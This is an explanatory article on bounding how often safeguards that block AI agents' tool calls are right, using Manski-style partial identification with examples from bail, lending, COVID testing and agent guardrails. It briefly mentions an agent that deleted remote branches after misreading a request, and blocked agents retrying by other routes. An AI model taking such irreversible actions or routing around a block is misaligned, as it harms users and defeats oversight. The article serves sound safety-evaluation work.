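# Bounding the precision of safeguards that block AI agent actions

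## What goes unobserved when a safeguard blocks an action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It writes a tool call, a short structured command such as "delete this file" or "refund this order", and a surrounding program executes the command. Some commands do damage, so developers often add a safeguard (a rule, a classifier or a human reviewer) that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. One way to judge a safeguard is to ask what share of its blocks were right. This share is hard to measure because a blocked action never runs and so has no consequences to inspect. Without further assumptions or data, an analyst can only calculate a range that contains the share. The methods for computing such ranges come largely from econometrics, where Charles Manski developed them from around 1990 for data with missing outcomes.

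### From proposed call to execution

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and users accept 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier, itself a language model, decides instead of the user. It checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, but not edits inside the project directory or tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations, and allows or blocks each call it checks. When it blocks a call, the call does not run, and the agent receives a refusal with a reason.

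In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", the parallel copies of a codebase on which programmers work. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern that matched a batch of them, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this because the request was vague, nobody could reverse the deletion, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

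If the user meant only the local branches, the block saved work that other people might have needed. If the user meant the remote branches and all of them were unused, the deletion would have been fine and the block was unnecessary. The log entry is the same in both cases. Anthropic adapted the example from an internal incident log, which includes a real deletion of remote branches after the model misread an instruction. Engineers could examine the result of that deletion because no safeguard had blocked it.

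### The four cells

As a running example, suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 actions and a safeguard reviews them all, blocking 1,000 and allowing 99,000. Investigators later find that 99 of the allowed actions did harm. Assume they missed none, although in practice some damage surfaces months later or never.

An action is "harmful if run" (Y = 1) if it would have caused harm had it executed at that moment, and harmless (Y = 0) otherwise. This label covers only that action, not what the agent does afterwards. A blocked agent may well retry by another route, which is why *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a study of guardrails for tool-using agents, describes a block as "a state transition, not the final outcome".

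Each of the 100,000 actions then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Harmful if run (Y = 1) | Harmless if run (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | ? | ? | 1,000 |
| Allowed | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
| Total | ? | ? | 100,000 |

The log fills the whole "allowed" row. For the "blocked" row it supplies only the total, and the column totals go missing as a consequence. Three symbols are enough to describe the table. The block rate b is the share of reviewed actions that the safeguard blocks, here 1%. The allowed harm rate p is the share of allowed actions that turned out harmful, here 0.1%. Block precision, q, is the share of blocked actions that were harmful if run, and the log contains no value for it. The other standard measures follow from these three:

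| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | share of harmful actions that the safeguard blocks | bq / (bq + (1 − b)p) | 1,000q / (1,000q + 99) |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks | b(1 − q) / (b(1 − q) + (1 − b)(1 − p)) | 1,000(1 − q) / (1,000(1 − q) + 98,901) |
| Residual harm | harm that still occurs with the safeguard in place | (1 − b)p per reviewed action | 99 harmful actions |
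| Prevented harm | harm that would have occurred without the safeguard and did not occur with it | bq per reviewed action | 1,000q harmful actions |

The two harm rows count every harmful action equally, whether it deleted a database or annoyed one customer. The formula for prevented harm also assumes that the agent doesn't try again after a block. Machine-learning papers usually call the detection rate "recall" and the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate". Anthropic also uses "false-positive rate", but reports misses as a "false-negative rate", which is one minus the detection rate.

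Residual harm is the only one of these quantities that does not depend on q. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 blocked actions would have been harmful if run. Then the safeguard caught 900 of 999 harmful actions, a detection rate of 90%, and its false-alarm rate was 0.1%. If only 50 would have been harmful, the detection rate drops to 34% (50 of 149) and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.95%. Both cases produce the same log, though most people would keep the first safeguard and might well scrap the second. The false-alarm rate is under 1% in both cases because harmless actions are so numerous, even though 95% of the second safeguard's blocks are mistakes.

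The block rate and false-alarm rate also depend on which actions count as reviewed. If the safeguard checked every call instead of skipping the safe tools, the company might add another 900,000 harmless file reads to the denominator. The block rate would then fall to 0.1% and the false-alarm rate would shrink about tenfold, but block precision, q, would not change. This makes q a more stable measure for comparing systems, though it is the one number missing from the log.

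### Selective labels

Courts and banks had this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named it, using bail as the main example. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court eventually learns whether the defendant came back for the hearing, but when the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what he or she would have done. The outcomes, or "labels", exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through.

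In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recounts consulting as a graduate student for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted as the model predicted. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record because the loan was never made. Similarly, a blocked tool call leaves no record of what it would have done.

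*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses one notation for bail, lending and medical testing. Each case has a true outcome Y* and a decision D, which equals 1 if the case went ahead and 0 if it did not. The data contain only the product, D × Y*, which is zero for every case the decision-maker turned away, whatever Y* would have been. Zeros beside the blocked actions on a dashboard therefore mean only that those actions did not run. They are not evidence that the actions were harmless or that the safeguard was right to stop them.

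The allowed actions are a poor stand-in for the blocked ones, because the safeguard picked them for looking safe. In the running example, applying their 0.1% harm rate to the 1,000 blocks would give one harmful action, no more than if the safeguard had blocked at random. Judges likewise release the defendants who look reliable, partly because of factors that aren't recorded in the case file. Rambachan and colleagues call these factors unobserved confounders, since they affect both the decision and the outcome. They make the released defendants a poor guide to the detained ones, even among people whose files look alike.

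D'Amour points out that engineers usually know exactly which inputs an AI system received, while a human decision-maker, such as a judge, may act on intangibles that nobody wrote down. An analyst with a safeguard classifier's full inputs can therefore, in principle, account for everything behind its decision. But the analyst may still lack overlap. Overlap means that actions with given features sometimes get through, so some of their outcomes can be observed. Rambachan and colleagues assume overlap for every type of case. A fixed rule that blocks all remote branch deletions violates this assumption completely, because no such deletion ever runs and there are no similar allowed actions to compare with.

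### Why more logs do not help

A bigger log would make only some of the numbers more precise. If 99 of 99,000 allowed actions are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying harm rate among allowed actions is about 0.08% to 0.12%. With ten times the traffic and the same harm rate, the interval narrows to roughly 0.094% to 0.106%.

The same tenfold increase turns 1,000 unlabelled blocks into 10,000 unlabelled blocks. The analyst knows no more about q than before.

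Econometricians call this second kind of ignorance a lack of identification. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, takes the distinction from Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term in 1949. Koopmans imagined that the researcher knew the full probability distribution behind the observations, as if from unlimited data, and called whatever remained uncertain an identification problem. The values of q consistent with that distribution form the identified set for q, which runs from 0 to 1 if we make no assumptions.

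Collecting more of the same log data cannot shrink the identified set, but Manski names two approaches that can: making stronger assumptions, or using a new sampling process that yields a different kind of data. For a safeguard, one might assume that blocked actions are at least as harmful on average as allowed ones, or have experts judge each block in a sample.

### Block counts in practice

Developers of deployed safeguards face the same gap. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber (2026) describe a guardrail that screens requests to customer-facing agents and the agents' replies. They list measuring false-positive and false-negative rates among the fundamental design questions for such a system, and they built a benchmark of benign, adversarial and out-of-domain interactions to test guardrails. They also report a very low false-block rate in production, which can't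 be calculated from block counts alone because somebody has to judge whether the blocked requests were legitimate.

The block log from a safeguard called POLAR is detailed, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the blocked actions had run. Kang, Cho and colleagues (*POLAR*, 2026) built the safeguard to stop actions that an agent could not undo. Before a call that changes something runs, the program searches a hand-written catalogue of tools for steps that would reverse it. It blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence, or if the sequence scores below 0.80 on a reversibility scale from 0 to 1. The team tested six agent models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service and tabulated all 1,745 blocked decisions.

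Of the 1,745 blocked calls, 910 were blocked because the search had found no acceptable way to reverse them. Another 833 involved a tool that the catalogue marks as having effects outside the system, and the last 2 exceeded the search's depth limit. Retail accounted for 662 blocks, airline for 569 and telecom for 514. The log gives the domain of each block and the reason the rule fired, but a rule about reversibility can fire on a good request. In retail, the most frequently blocked tools included those that return or exchange delivered orders, which are common customer requests. One agent model was blocked from making returns 150 times. Nobody labelled the calls as harmful or harmless, or as authorised or unauthorised, and Kang and colleagues state that the log therefore cannot establish how many blocks were false or how much harm they prevented.

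The task scores don't show that POLAR blocks the right calls either. In one set of airline tests, POLAR raised an agent's average score by 0.080, while a stripped-down variant that vetoed nearly every state-changing call raised it by 0.087. The difference is well within the noise, so on this evidence the gain could come from blocking many calls, without any skill at picking out the right ones.

Sorting the traffic into attacks and ordinary use does not establish whether a block was correct either. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guardrail that would stop at least one call in 72.6% of the attack episodes and 76.2% of the benign episodes on the DTap benchmark, most often because the agent lacked authority for the call. An agent can overstep its authority while serving an honest user, so a block in a benign episode is not necessarily a false alarm.

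Some benchmarks let an evaluator check whether a block was correct. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests retail agents against manipulative customers and annotates its tasks with the safe actions and the forbidden tools, so an evaluator can classify a blocked call without running it. If a guard blocks a refund in a benign episode, the block was a mistake if the refund is among the annotated safe actions, and correct if the call uses a forbidden tool. A bare count of blocks in benign episodes would count both as mistakes. Live traffic lacks such annotations, and even these record whether an action was authorised, which is not quite the same as whether it was harmful. For example, an agent can issue a refund without permission that the shop owed the customer anyway.

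## Bounds that assume nothing about the blocked actions

Manski worked out his basic bound for a colleague with missing data. In the mid-1980s Irving Piliavin, a social-work researcher, wanted to know how likely a homeless person in Minneapolis was to have a home six months later. He had interviewed a random sample of homeless people but could not find all of them again. Manski told the econometrician Elie Tamer in an interview that Piliavin knew of only two remedies, assuming that people had dropped out at random or assuming a particular mathematical model of who dropped out, and didn't believe either assumption. Manski (1988) set out a bound that needs neither in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 1989. The bound applies almost unchanged to a safeguard's log, with blocked actions in place of the people Piliavin could not find.

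### Splitting the harm rate

The derivation starts from the law of total probability: the overall rate of an event is the weighted average of its rates in each part of the population. For proposed actions:

P(Y = 1) = P(allowed) × P(Y = 1 | allowed) + P(blocked) × P(Y = 1 | blocked)

With the symbols introduced earlier, the right-hand side is (1 − b)p + bq. The log gives b = 1% and p = 0.1%, so the allowed actions contribute 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.099%. The log gives nothing for q. But q is a share, so it cannot be less than 0 or more than 1, and substituting those two values gives the bound:

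(1 − b)p ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ (1 − b)p + b

In the running example, between 0.099% and 1.099% of all proposals would be harmful if run. The interval is exactly b wide, because b is the share of proposals whose outcomes the safeguard hid by blocking them. Changing p moves the interval but does not change its width.

Piliavin's interval was much wider because he had lost far more of his sample. His team interviewed 106 men and found 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had homes. The share of all 106 with homes was therefore between 20%, if all 42 missing men were still homeless, and 59%, if all 42 had found homes. For women, with 17 of 31 missing, the range was 10% to 65%.

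An analyst can also compute the interval separately for each kind of action. Suppose 10,000 of the company's proposals are shell commands, and the safeguard blocks 900 of them and 100 of the other 90,000 proposals. The interval for shell commands is then 9 percentage points wide, and the interval for everything else is about 0.11 points wide. The average width, weighted by traffic, is still one point, so splitting the log shows which kinds of action the uncertainty comes from but doesn't reduce it overall.

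The derivation relies on "harmful if run" being a yes-or-no label. If harm is measured in dollars instead, a single blocked action could have cost any amount, so the average loss per proposal has no upper bound unless somebody can cap the damage from one action. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) shows that percentiles are easier to bound than averages. In the running example, the median loss must be zero because more than half of all proposals ran and did no harm. But 1% of outcomes are hidden, so the log provides no upper bound on any percentile above the 99th, and those percentiles matter most if an agent's damage comes mainly from rare disasters.

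### Two worlds behind one log

Two companies could both have logs that match the running example, even if all 1,000 blocked actions at one company would have been harmless and all 1,000 at the other would have done harm.

| Quantity | No blocked action harmful (q = 0) | Every blocked action harmful (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Block precision | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful blocked actions | 0 | 1,000 |
| Harm rate among all proposals | 0.099% | 1.099% |
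| Detection rate | 0% | 91.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 0% |

As q rises, the detection rate only rises and the false-alarm rate only falls, so these two columns contain the highest and lowest possible values of every quantity. The detection rate can be at most b / (b + (1 − b)p), and the false-alarm rate at most b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − p)). The detection rate cannot exceed 91.0%, even if every blocked action was harmful, because the safeguard let 99 harmful actions through. If an analyst's assumptions limit q separately for many types of action, there are many unknowns instead of one. Rambachan and colleagues handle that case with linear-fractional programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a ratio.

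These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without more data or stronger assumptions. The two companies have identical logs, and each end of each range is the true value at one of them, so a narrower range would be wrong for at least one company. The values in between are possible too, because any number of the blocked actions, from 0 to 1,000, could have been harmful without changing the log.

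In one of these worlds, only one blocked action was harmful and the detection rate was 1%, the same rate that blocking at random would achieve. Manski notes that, in general, when some outcomes are hidden, the data alone cannot refute the hypothesis that the hidden outcomes are distributed like the visible ones. So the log is consistent with a safeguard that has no skill, and also with one that has never blocked a harmless action.

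The rows of the table also change together, because they all depend on q. A detection rate of 50% would mean that 99 blocked actions were harmful, which would make block precision 9.9% and the false-alarm rate 0.90%. Combining a detection rate from one column with a false-alarm rate from the other would be a mistake, because no single value of q produces both. Econometricians call a set that includes such impossible combinations an outer region. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, credits Manski with pointing out in 1994 that bounds can be sharp at each point of a distribution and still form only an outer region for the distribution as a whole.

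### Why the false-alarm rate is nearly known and precision is not

Each rate in the table is a share of some group of actions, and its range is wider when blocking hides the outcomes of more of that group. Block precision, q, is a share of the blocked actions, whose outcomes are all hidden. The log is therefore consistent with any q from 0 to 1, whatever the values of b and p.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks. The company can see 98,901 harmless actions in the log, and at most 1,000 more can be among the blocks, so even in the worst case it can see about 99% of all harmless actions. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the safeguard blocks. The company can see only 99 harmful actions, and up to 1,000 more may be among the blocks, so the range for the detection rate is almost as wide as the range for precision.

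This works only while blocks are rare. If the safeguard blocked 30,000 of the 100,000 proposals and the harm rate among the rest stayed the same, its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 30%.

A narrow range is also less useful here than it looks, because its upper bound is essentially the block rate. The company could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of at most 1.0% without examining any blocks, and so could a company whose safeguard blocks 1% of actions at random.

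### A log ten times as long

A longer log cannot narrow the range for q or for anything calculated from q. With ten times the traffic and the same b and p, every percentage in the table stays the same, while the range for the number of harmful blocked actions widens to between 0 and 10,000.

The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reached a practical version of this conclusion in 1954, when they reviewed the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, for which many people had declined to be interviewed. In Tamer's interview, Manski credits them with observing that spending money to persuade someone who has refused often does more good than spending it on a larger sample. The equivalent for a safeguard is to find out what some of the blocked actions would have done, rather than wait for more traffic.

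A longer log can even entrench a mistake if developers use it to retrain the safeguard. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) analyses a gate that scores an agent's candidate actions, executes only those above a cut-off and learns from the results. If the gate wrongly scores a candidate below the cut-off, the candidate never runs, so no outcome corrects the score. Choosing at random only among candidates above the cut-off does not help, because those below it still never run.

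### When investigators miss harm

So far the 99 harmful allowed actions have been an exact count. Investigators could easily have missed some, such as a corrupted record that nobody has opened yet. Then 99 is only a minimum, and residual harm, the one quantity that the log seemed to settle, becomes uncertain as well. Block precision is unaffected, since it could already be anything. The upper limits on the other rates change as follows:

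| Share of harm among allowed actions that investigators found | All | Half | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful allowed actions | 99 | 198 | 990 |
| Highest possible harm rate among all proposals | 1.099% | 1.198% | 1.990% |
| Highest possible detection rate | 91.0% | 83.5% | 50.3% |
| Highest possible false-alarm rate | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.01% |

The detection rate falls most. If investigators found only a tenth of the harm, even a safeguard that never made a wrong block would have caught only about half of the harmful actions. The false-alarm rate hardly changes, because reclassifying a few hundred harmless actions as harmful barely changes a group of almost 99,000.

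Without a limit on how much harm investigators missed, most of the bounds become uninformative. All 99,000 allowed actions might have been harmful, so the harm rate among all proposals could be 100%. The false-alarm rate could also be 100%, since the only harmless actions might be the ones the safeguard blocked. Two limits still hold. At least 0.099% of proposals were harmful, and the detection rate was at most 91.0%, because finding more harm among the allowed actions can only lower it. A company that wants tighter bounds needs some estimate of how much of the harm its investigators find, perhaps from having a separate team re-examine a sample of allowed actions.

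### "The client needs a point"

Many researchers have found intervals like these too wide to use. Cochran himself later called such bounds "distressingly wide" in his textbook, according to Manski. When Manski presented the idea at a conference in the late 1980s, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "You can't give the client the bound. The client needs a point." Seminar audiences and referees also objected, saying "Nothing in, nothing out."

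Manski's answer, as he told Tamer, was that the widest interval is only a starting point. The analyst reports it, then adds assumptions one at a time, reporting how much each narrows the interval, until they are strong enough to give a single number. Readers can stop at the last assumption they believe. A client who insists on a single number gets it along with the assumptions it depends on.

This reflects what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which Dominitz and Manski (2025) restate in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. They especially criticize the habit of assuming that missing cases resemble observed cases with the same recorded features, which they think researchers often accept by convention, whether or not it is correct. A safeguard's owner might be more tempted by the opposite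 assumption. A dashboard that counts every block as a prevented incident assumes that q is 1, but the number it shows looks like a measurement. Manski (2026) adds in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that scientists who want people to believe what they say they know should be honest about what they don't know.

For block precision, though, the critics have a point. The interval is 0 to 100%, so the log doesn't narrow it at all, and Manski's reply is in effect that later assumptions will. For other quantities, the interval's usefulness depends on the decision. Suppose the company would consider running its agents without the safeguard if fewer than 2% of their proposals were harmful. Without any assumption about the blocked actions, the log shows that the rate is at most 1.099%, which is below that limit (provided the investigators missed little). If the limit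 were 0.5%, the same interval wouldn't show whether the rate was below it.

### Comparisons that hold in every world

Hidden outcomes can make it impossible even to tell which of two predictors is better. In a small example from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), outcomes are visible for a quarter of the cases, and half of those outcomes are 0 and half are 1. One predictor always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the average loss over the worst half of cases is 0.25 for the predictor that always predicts 0 and 1 for the other. If all the hidden outcomes are 1, the two figures swap, but the visible records are the same in both scenarios.

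Yet some comparisons are the same whatever the hidden outcomes were. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) prove this in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, without assuming anything about how cases came to be hidden. They study an algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups, such as whom to release on bail. They judge it by its error rate in each group and by the difference between the groups in the share of people who get a "yes". They ask whether another algorithm would make fewer errors in both groups without widening that difference.

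Their proof assumes that the existing algorithm was right about every hidden case, which is the assumption most favourable to it. Where a challenger agrees with the existing algorithm, a hidden outcome cannot affect the comparison. Where they disagree, one of them is right, and the proof assumes it is the existing algorithm. A challenger that still does better in both groups would therefore do better whatever the hidden outcomes are. Liu and colleagues show that such a challenger exists whenever the visible data show that the existing algorithm is not already efficient. They also give a formula for the largest improvement that anyone can guarantee to both groups.

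The same reasoning applies to the running example if we ignore groups. Suppose that 50 of the 99 harmful allowed actions were refunds to a newly added bank account, and that only 20 harmless allowed actions fit this description. A new safeguard that kept all the old blocks and also blocked these refunds would make 50 fewer misses and 20 more false alarms. That is 30 fewer errors, whatever the 1,000 blocked actions would have done. If the new safeguard also released 10 of the blocked actions, the guaranteed improvement would drop to 20, because all 10 might be harmful. Without further assumptions, nobody could guarantee that a safeguard that only released blocked actions would be an improvement, so a company that acted only on guaranteed improvements would end up blocking more and more.

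The theorems of Liu and colleagues assume that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which few companies would accept for an agent that can delete a database. They also require every combination of recorded features to have some visible outcomes, including both harmful and harmless ones. A rule that blocks every remote branch deletion does not meet this requirement. Liu and colleagues are still developing the statistical procedure for applying the unrestricted results to a finite sample and have not yet published an application to real data.

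## Narrowing the bounds with orderings, caps and substitute labels

From the log alone, block precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Assumptions about the blocked actions can narrow this range. The weakest assumptions compare blocked actions with allowed ones, and stronger ones cap the overall harm rate or rely on a substitute label for each block.

### Blocked actions are at least as harmful as allowed ones

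Almost anyone who installs a safeguard believes that the actions it blocks are, on average, at least as harmful as the ones it allows (q ≥ p). Under this assumption, block precision in the running example is between 0.1% and 100%, so at least one of the 1,000 blocked actions was harmful. The detection rate is at least 1%.

This ordering rules out only the case in which none of the 1,000 blocked actions was harmful. That case could still occur if a filter blocked every command containing the word "kill", which programmers use to stop a stuck program, while attackers worded their commands to get past it.

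The ordering can also fail because of which events are logged as blocks. Rambachan and colleagues applied it to 372,346 loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, assuming that unfunded applications were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features. But some applications were unfunded because the applicant declined the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere, and people with better offers may well be safer borrowers. A safeguard's log has the same weakness if it records every action a user declines as a block, since users also decline harmless actions they no longer want.

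The same ordering achieved much more in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, wanted to know what share of people had caught the virus when health services had tested almost nobody. Testing rules favoured people with symptoms or a known contact, so they assumed that the infection rate among untested people was no higher than among tested people. Their intervals for 6 April 2020 were:

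| | Share of people tested | Positive results among the tested | Share of people infected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% |

Without the ordering, each interval would have been more than 98 percentage points wide. Much of the remaining width came from possible false negatives. Manski and Molinari assumed that up to 40% of people who tested negative were infected, so the upper bound for Illinois was 19.5% plus 40% of the other 80.5%, or about 52%. With perfect tests it would have been 19.5%. By 24 April Illinois had tripled the share of people tested, but its interval had hardly changed, at 0.4% to 52.5%.

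The ordering helped because the untested people were the safer group, so the rate among tested people gave an upper bound. With a safeguard, the unobserved outcomes belong to the riskier group, the blocked actions, so the harm rate among allowed actions gives only a lower bound on block precision. A lower bound of 0.1% excludes almost nothing, but if 20% of allowed actions did harm, the same assumption would put block precision at 20% or more.

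A company can get a higher floor by observing a group with fewer hidden outcomes. Sacks, Menachemi and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn about SARS-CoV-2 prevalence from testing and hospital data?*, did this for Indiana. In their best week, Manski and Molinari's ordering put the share of residents with an active infection between 0.05% and 4.5%. They then used data on patients admitted to hospital for reasons unrelated to COVID-19, such as childbirth or a car accident. From May 2020 on, hospitals tested 25% to 40% of these patients, while weekly testing in the whole population never went much above 3%. If these patients were at least as likely to be infected as other residents, the ceiling falls to 2.2%. If they were exactly as likely, the floor also rises, to 0.7%. Estimates from a random-sample survey of the state fell inside the bounds from the "at least as likely" assumption.

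For a safeguard, the equivalent might be one team whose agents receive warnings instead of blocks. If 30% of the flagged actions on that team did harm, and the other teams' blocked actions would have been at least as likely to do harm, block precision for the other teams is at least 30%. The company would have to defend that comparison between teams, just as Sacks and colleagues had to defend their comparison between patients and other residents.

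Other researchers narrowed the pandemic intervals by assuming more about who got tested. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* obtains much narrower intervals by imposing some structure on that selection process, but includes a warning that bounds allowing for errors in the model would be wider. Stoye (2020) reused Manski and Molinari's data and limited how strongly testing could favour infected people. This approach is close to the odds-ratio limits discussed later for safeguards. Even his weakest bounds put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of influenza.

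### Harm rises with the risk score

Many safeguards are classifiers that give each action a risk score and block everything above a cut-off. Suppose the harm rate never falls as the score rises. Blocked actions all score higher than allowed ones, so they must be at least as harmful as the allowed actions in any score band:

q ≥ the highest harm rate in any band of allowed actions

Suppose the safeguard in the running example blocks actions that score above 0.9, and the 99,000 allowed actions divide as follows:

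| Risk score | Allowed actions | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 90,000 | 18 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 7,000 | 41 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

Block precision is now between 2% and 100%. At least 20 blocked actions were harmful, and the detection rate is at least 17% (20 of 119). The lower bound on precision is twenty times the one from the simple ordering because the analyst compares the blocked actions with the riskiest allowed actions instead of the average allowed action.

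Manski and Molinari used the same reasoning with dates in place of scores. The share of people who have ever caught the virus cannot fall over time, so a lower bound for one date also holds for every later date. For each date, the analyst can therefore use the highest lower bound found up to then. Econometricians call an ordered variable used this way, here the date, a monotone instrumental variable. In the pandemic data, this method raised the lower bounds only modestly.

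The harm rate just below the cut-off is probably higher than 2%, but estimates from finer bands are less reliable. One harmful action in a band of ten gives a rate of 10%, and the highest rate among many small bands is often just luck. Even with 2,000 actions in the top band, the 95% confidence interval for its harm rate runs from about 1.5% to 2.7%. It is safer to fix the bands in advance and use the lower end of that interval as the floor.

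The log can be used to partly check the assumption. If the harm rate fell from one band of allowed actions to a higher-scoring band by more than chance could explain, the assumption would be wrong. The harm rate rises in the table, but this doesn't show that it keeps rising above 0.9, where classifiers may make a different kind of mistake. For example, a command that wipes a temporary folder might score 0.99 because it looks alarming, while a refund to the wrong customer might score 0.7 because it looks routine. If most blocked actions were like the folder command, block precision could be below 2% even though the harm rate rose steadily up to the cut-off. The score also has to measure harm, rather than something looser such as reversibility, which POLAR scores.

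### A cap on the overall harm rate

Both orderings raise the floor and leave the ceiling at 100%. To lower the ceiling, the analyst needs a limit on how many of all proposals, blocked and allowed together, would be harmful if run. Call this cap h. The overall harm rate is (1 − b)p + bq, so if it is at most h:

q ≤ (h − (1 − b)p) / b

If at most 0.5% of the company's proposals are harmful, block precision is at most (0.5% − 0.099%) / 1%, or 40.1%. At most 500 proposals are harmful and 99 of those got through, so at most 401 of the 1,000 blocked proposals were harmful.

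Dividing by b makes the result sensitive to the cap. With a block rate of 1%, raising the cap by a tenth of a percentage point raises the ceiling by ten percentage points, and a cap above 1.099% has no effect. The company therefore needs to know the overall harm rate quite precisely, and even more precisely if its safeguard blocks fewer actions.

It might get the cap from a trial period before it switched the safeguard on. Attackers may have arrived since then, or a new model may propose riskier actions. The investigators may also have missed harm during the trial. If they missed half of it then and miss half of it now, the true values of h and p are both twice as high, and the ceiling doubles to 80.2%.

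Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, tested how much a known overall rate helps in medicine, where doctors decide whom to test and only tested patients have results. In their statistical model, a patient's risk depends on recorded features and on something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looks, and riskier patients are more likely to be tested. They tried adding two kinds of outside knowledge to the model. One was the overall rate of the disease, and the other was that certain features, such as height, affect who gets tested only through the patient's risk.

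On 200 synthetic datasets with known true values, either kind of knowledge generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate. The one exception was that the knowledge about features did not improve accuracy for the parameter measuring how much the unrecorded factors matter.

Balachandar and colleagues also applied the model to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and about 3% of those received a breast cancer diagnosis. They fixed the overall rate at 2%, based on national statistics. By the same arithmetic as for the safeguard, the average risk for the women without a mammogram is then about 1%.

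Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk were diagnosed, against 1.8% of the fifth with the lowest. The predictions for untested women could be checked only for those who returned for a later visit, among whom the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. Without the fixed overall rate, the model learned that breast cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts the medical evidence. The UK does not routinely screen women under 50, so the younger women who had mammograms were at unusually high risk, and the model generalized from them to all women their age.

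The age result is also a reason for caution about relying on risk scores. If human reviewers can override the safeguard and release high-scoring actions they have checked, the released actions will be unusually safe. Harm will then seem to fall at the highest scores even if it actually rises.

The medical example could use national cancer statistics, but few companies will have anything comparable for their agents' proposals. Balachandar and colleagues point out that their model can also accept an approximate rate. For a safeguard, a cautious cap on the rate is more realistic than a single figure. The model also relies on assumptions about how risk and testing are related, while the simple formula for the ceiling doesn't.

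### A substitute label for every blocked action

A company can grade the blocked actions directly instead of limiting q from outside. It could ask another language model to judge from the context whether each action would have done harm, or replay the action in a copy of the system. Both methods produce errors. For example, a replay can show which branches a command would have deleted, but not whether a colleague still needed them.

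Rambachan and colleagues call such a substitute a proxy outcome. One of their examples uses credit card default as a proxy for default on a mortgage the bank never granted. They assume that the proxy agrees with the truth equally often among observed and unobserved cases with the same recorded features. For a safeguard, the company would measure how often the judge agrees with the truth on allowed actions and assume the same rate for blocked ones.

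Let j be the share of blocked actions that the judge calls harmful, and a the share on which it is right. If x is the share of blocked actions that are harmful and that the judge also calls harmful, the blocked actions divide into four groups:

| | Judge calls it harmful | Judge calls it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful if run | x | 1 − j − a + x |
| Harmless if run | j − x | a − x |

The top row adds up to block precision, so q = 1 − j − a + 2x. No group can be smaller than zero, which means x is at least a + j − 1 (or zero, if that is larger) and at most the smaller of a and j. Substituting those limits gives the bounds:

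|1 − a − j| ≤ q ≤ 1 − |a − j|

Suppose the judge calls 60% of the blocks harmful. If it is right 95% of the time, it made 50 mistakes on the 1,000 blocked actions. If all 50 were false alarms, 550 blocked actions were harmful, and if all 50 were missed harm, 650 were. Less accurate judges give wider ranges:

| Judge's agreement with the truth | Block precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 59% to 61% | 85.6% to 86.0% |
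| 95% | 55% to 65% | 84.7% to 86.8% |
| 90% | 50% to 70% | 83.5% to 87.6% |
| 70% | 30% to 90% | 75.2% to 90.1% |

Rambachan and colleagues prove that these bounds are sharp. They also give a shorter formula without the absolute-value signs, which is valid only when j ≤ a and j + a ≤ 1. The shorter formula suits a proxy that is rarely positive. Here, with 95% agreement, it would give a floor of −55%.

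### Why agreement may not carry over

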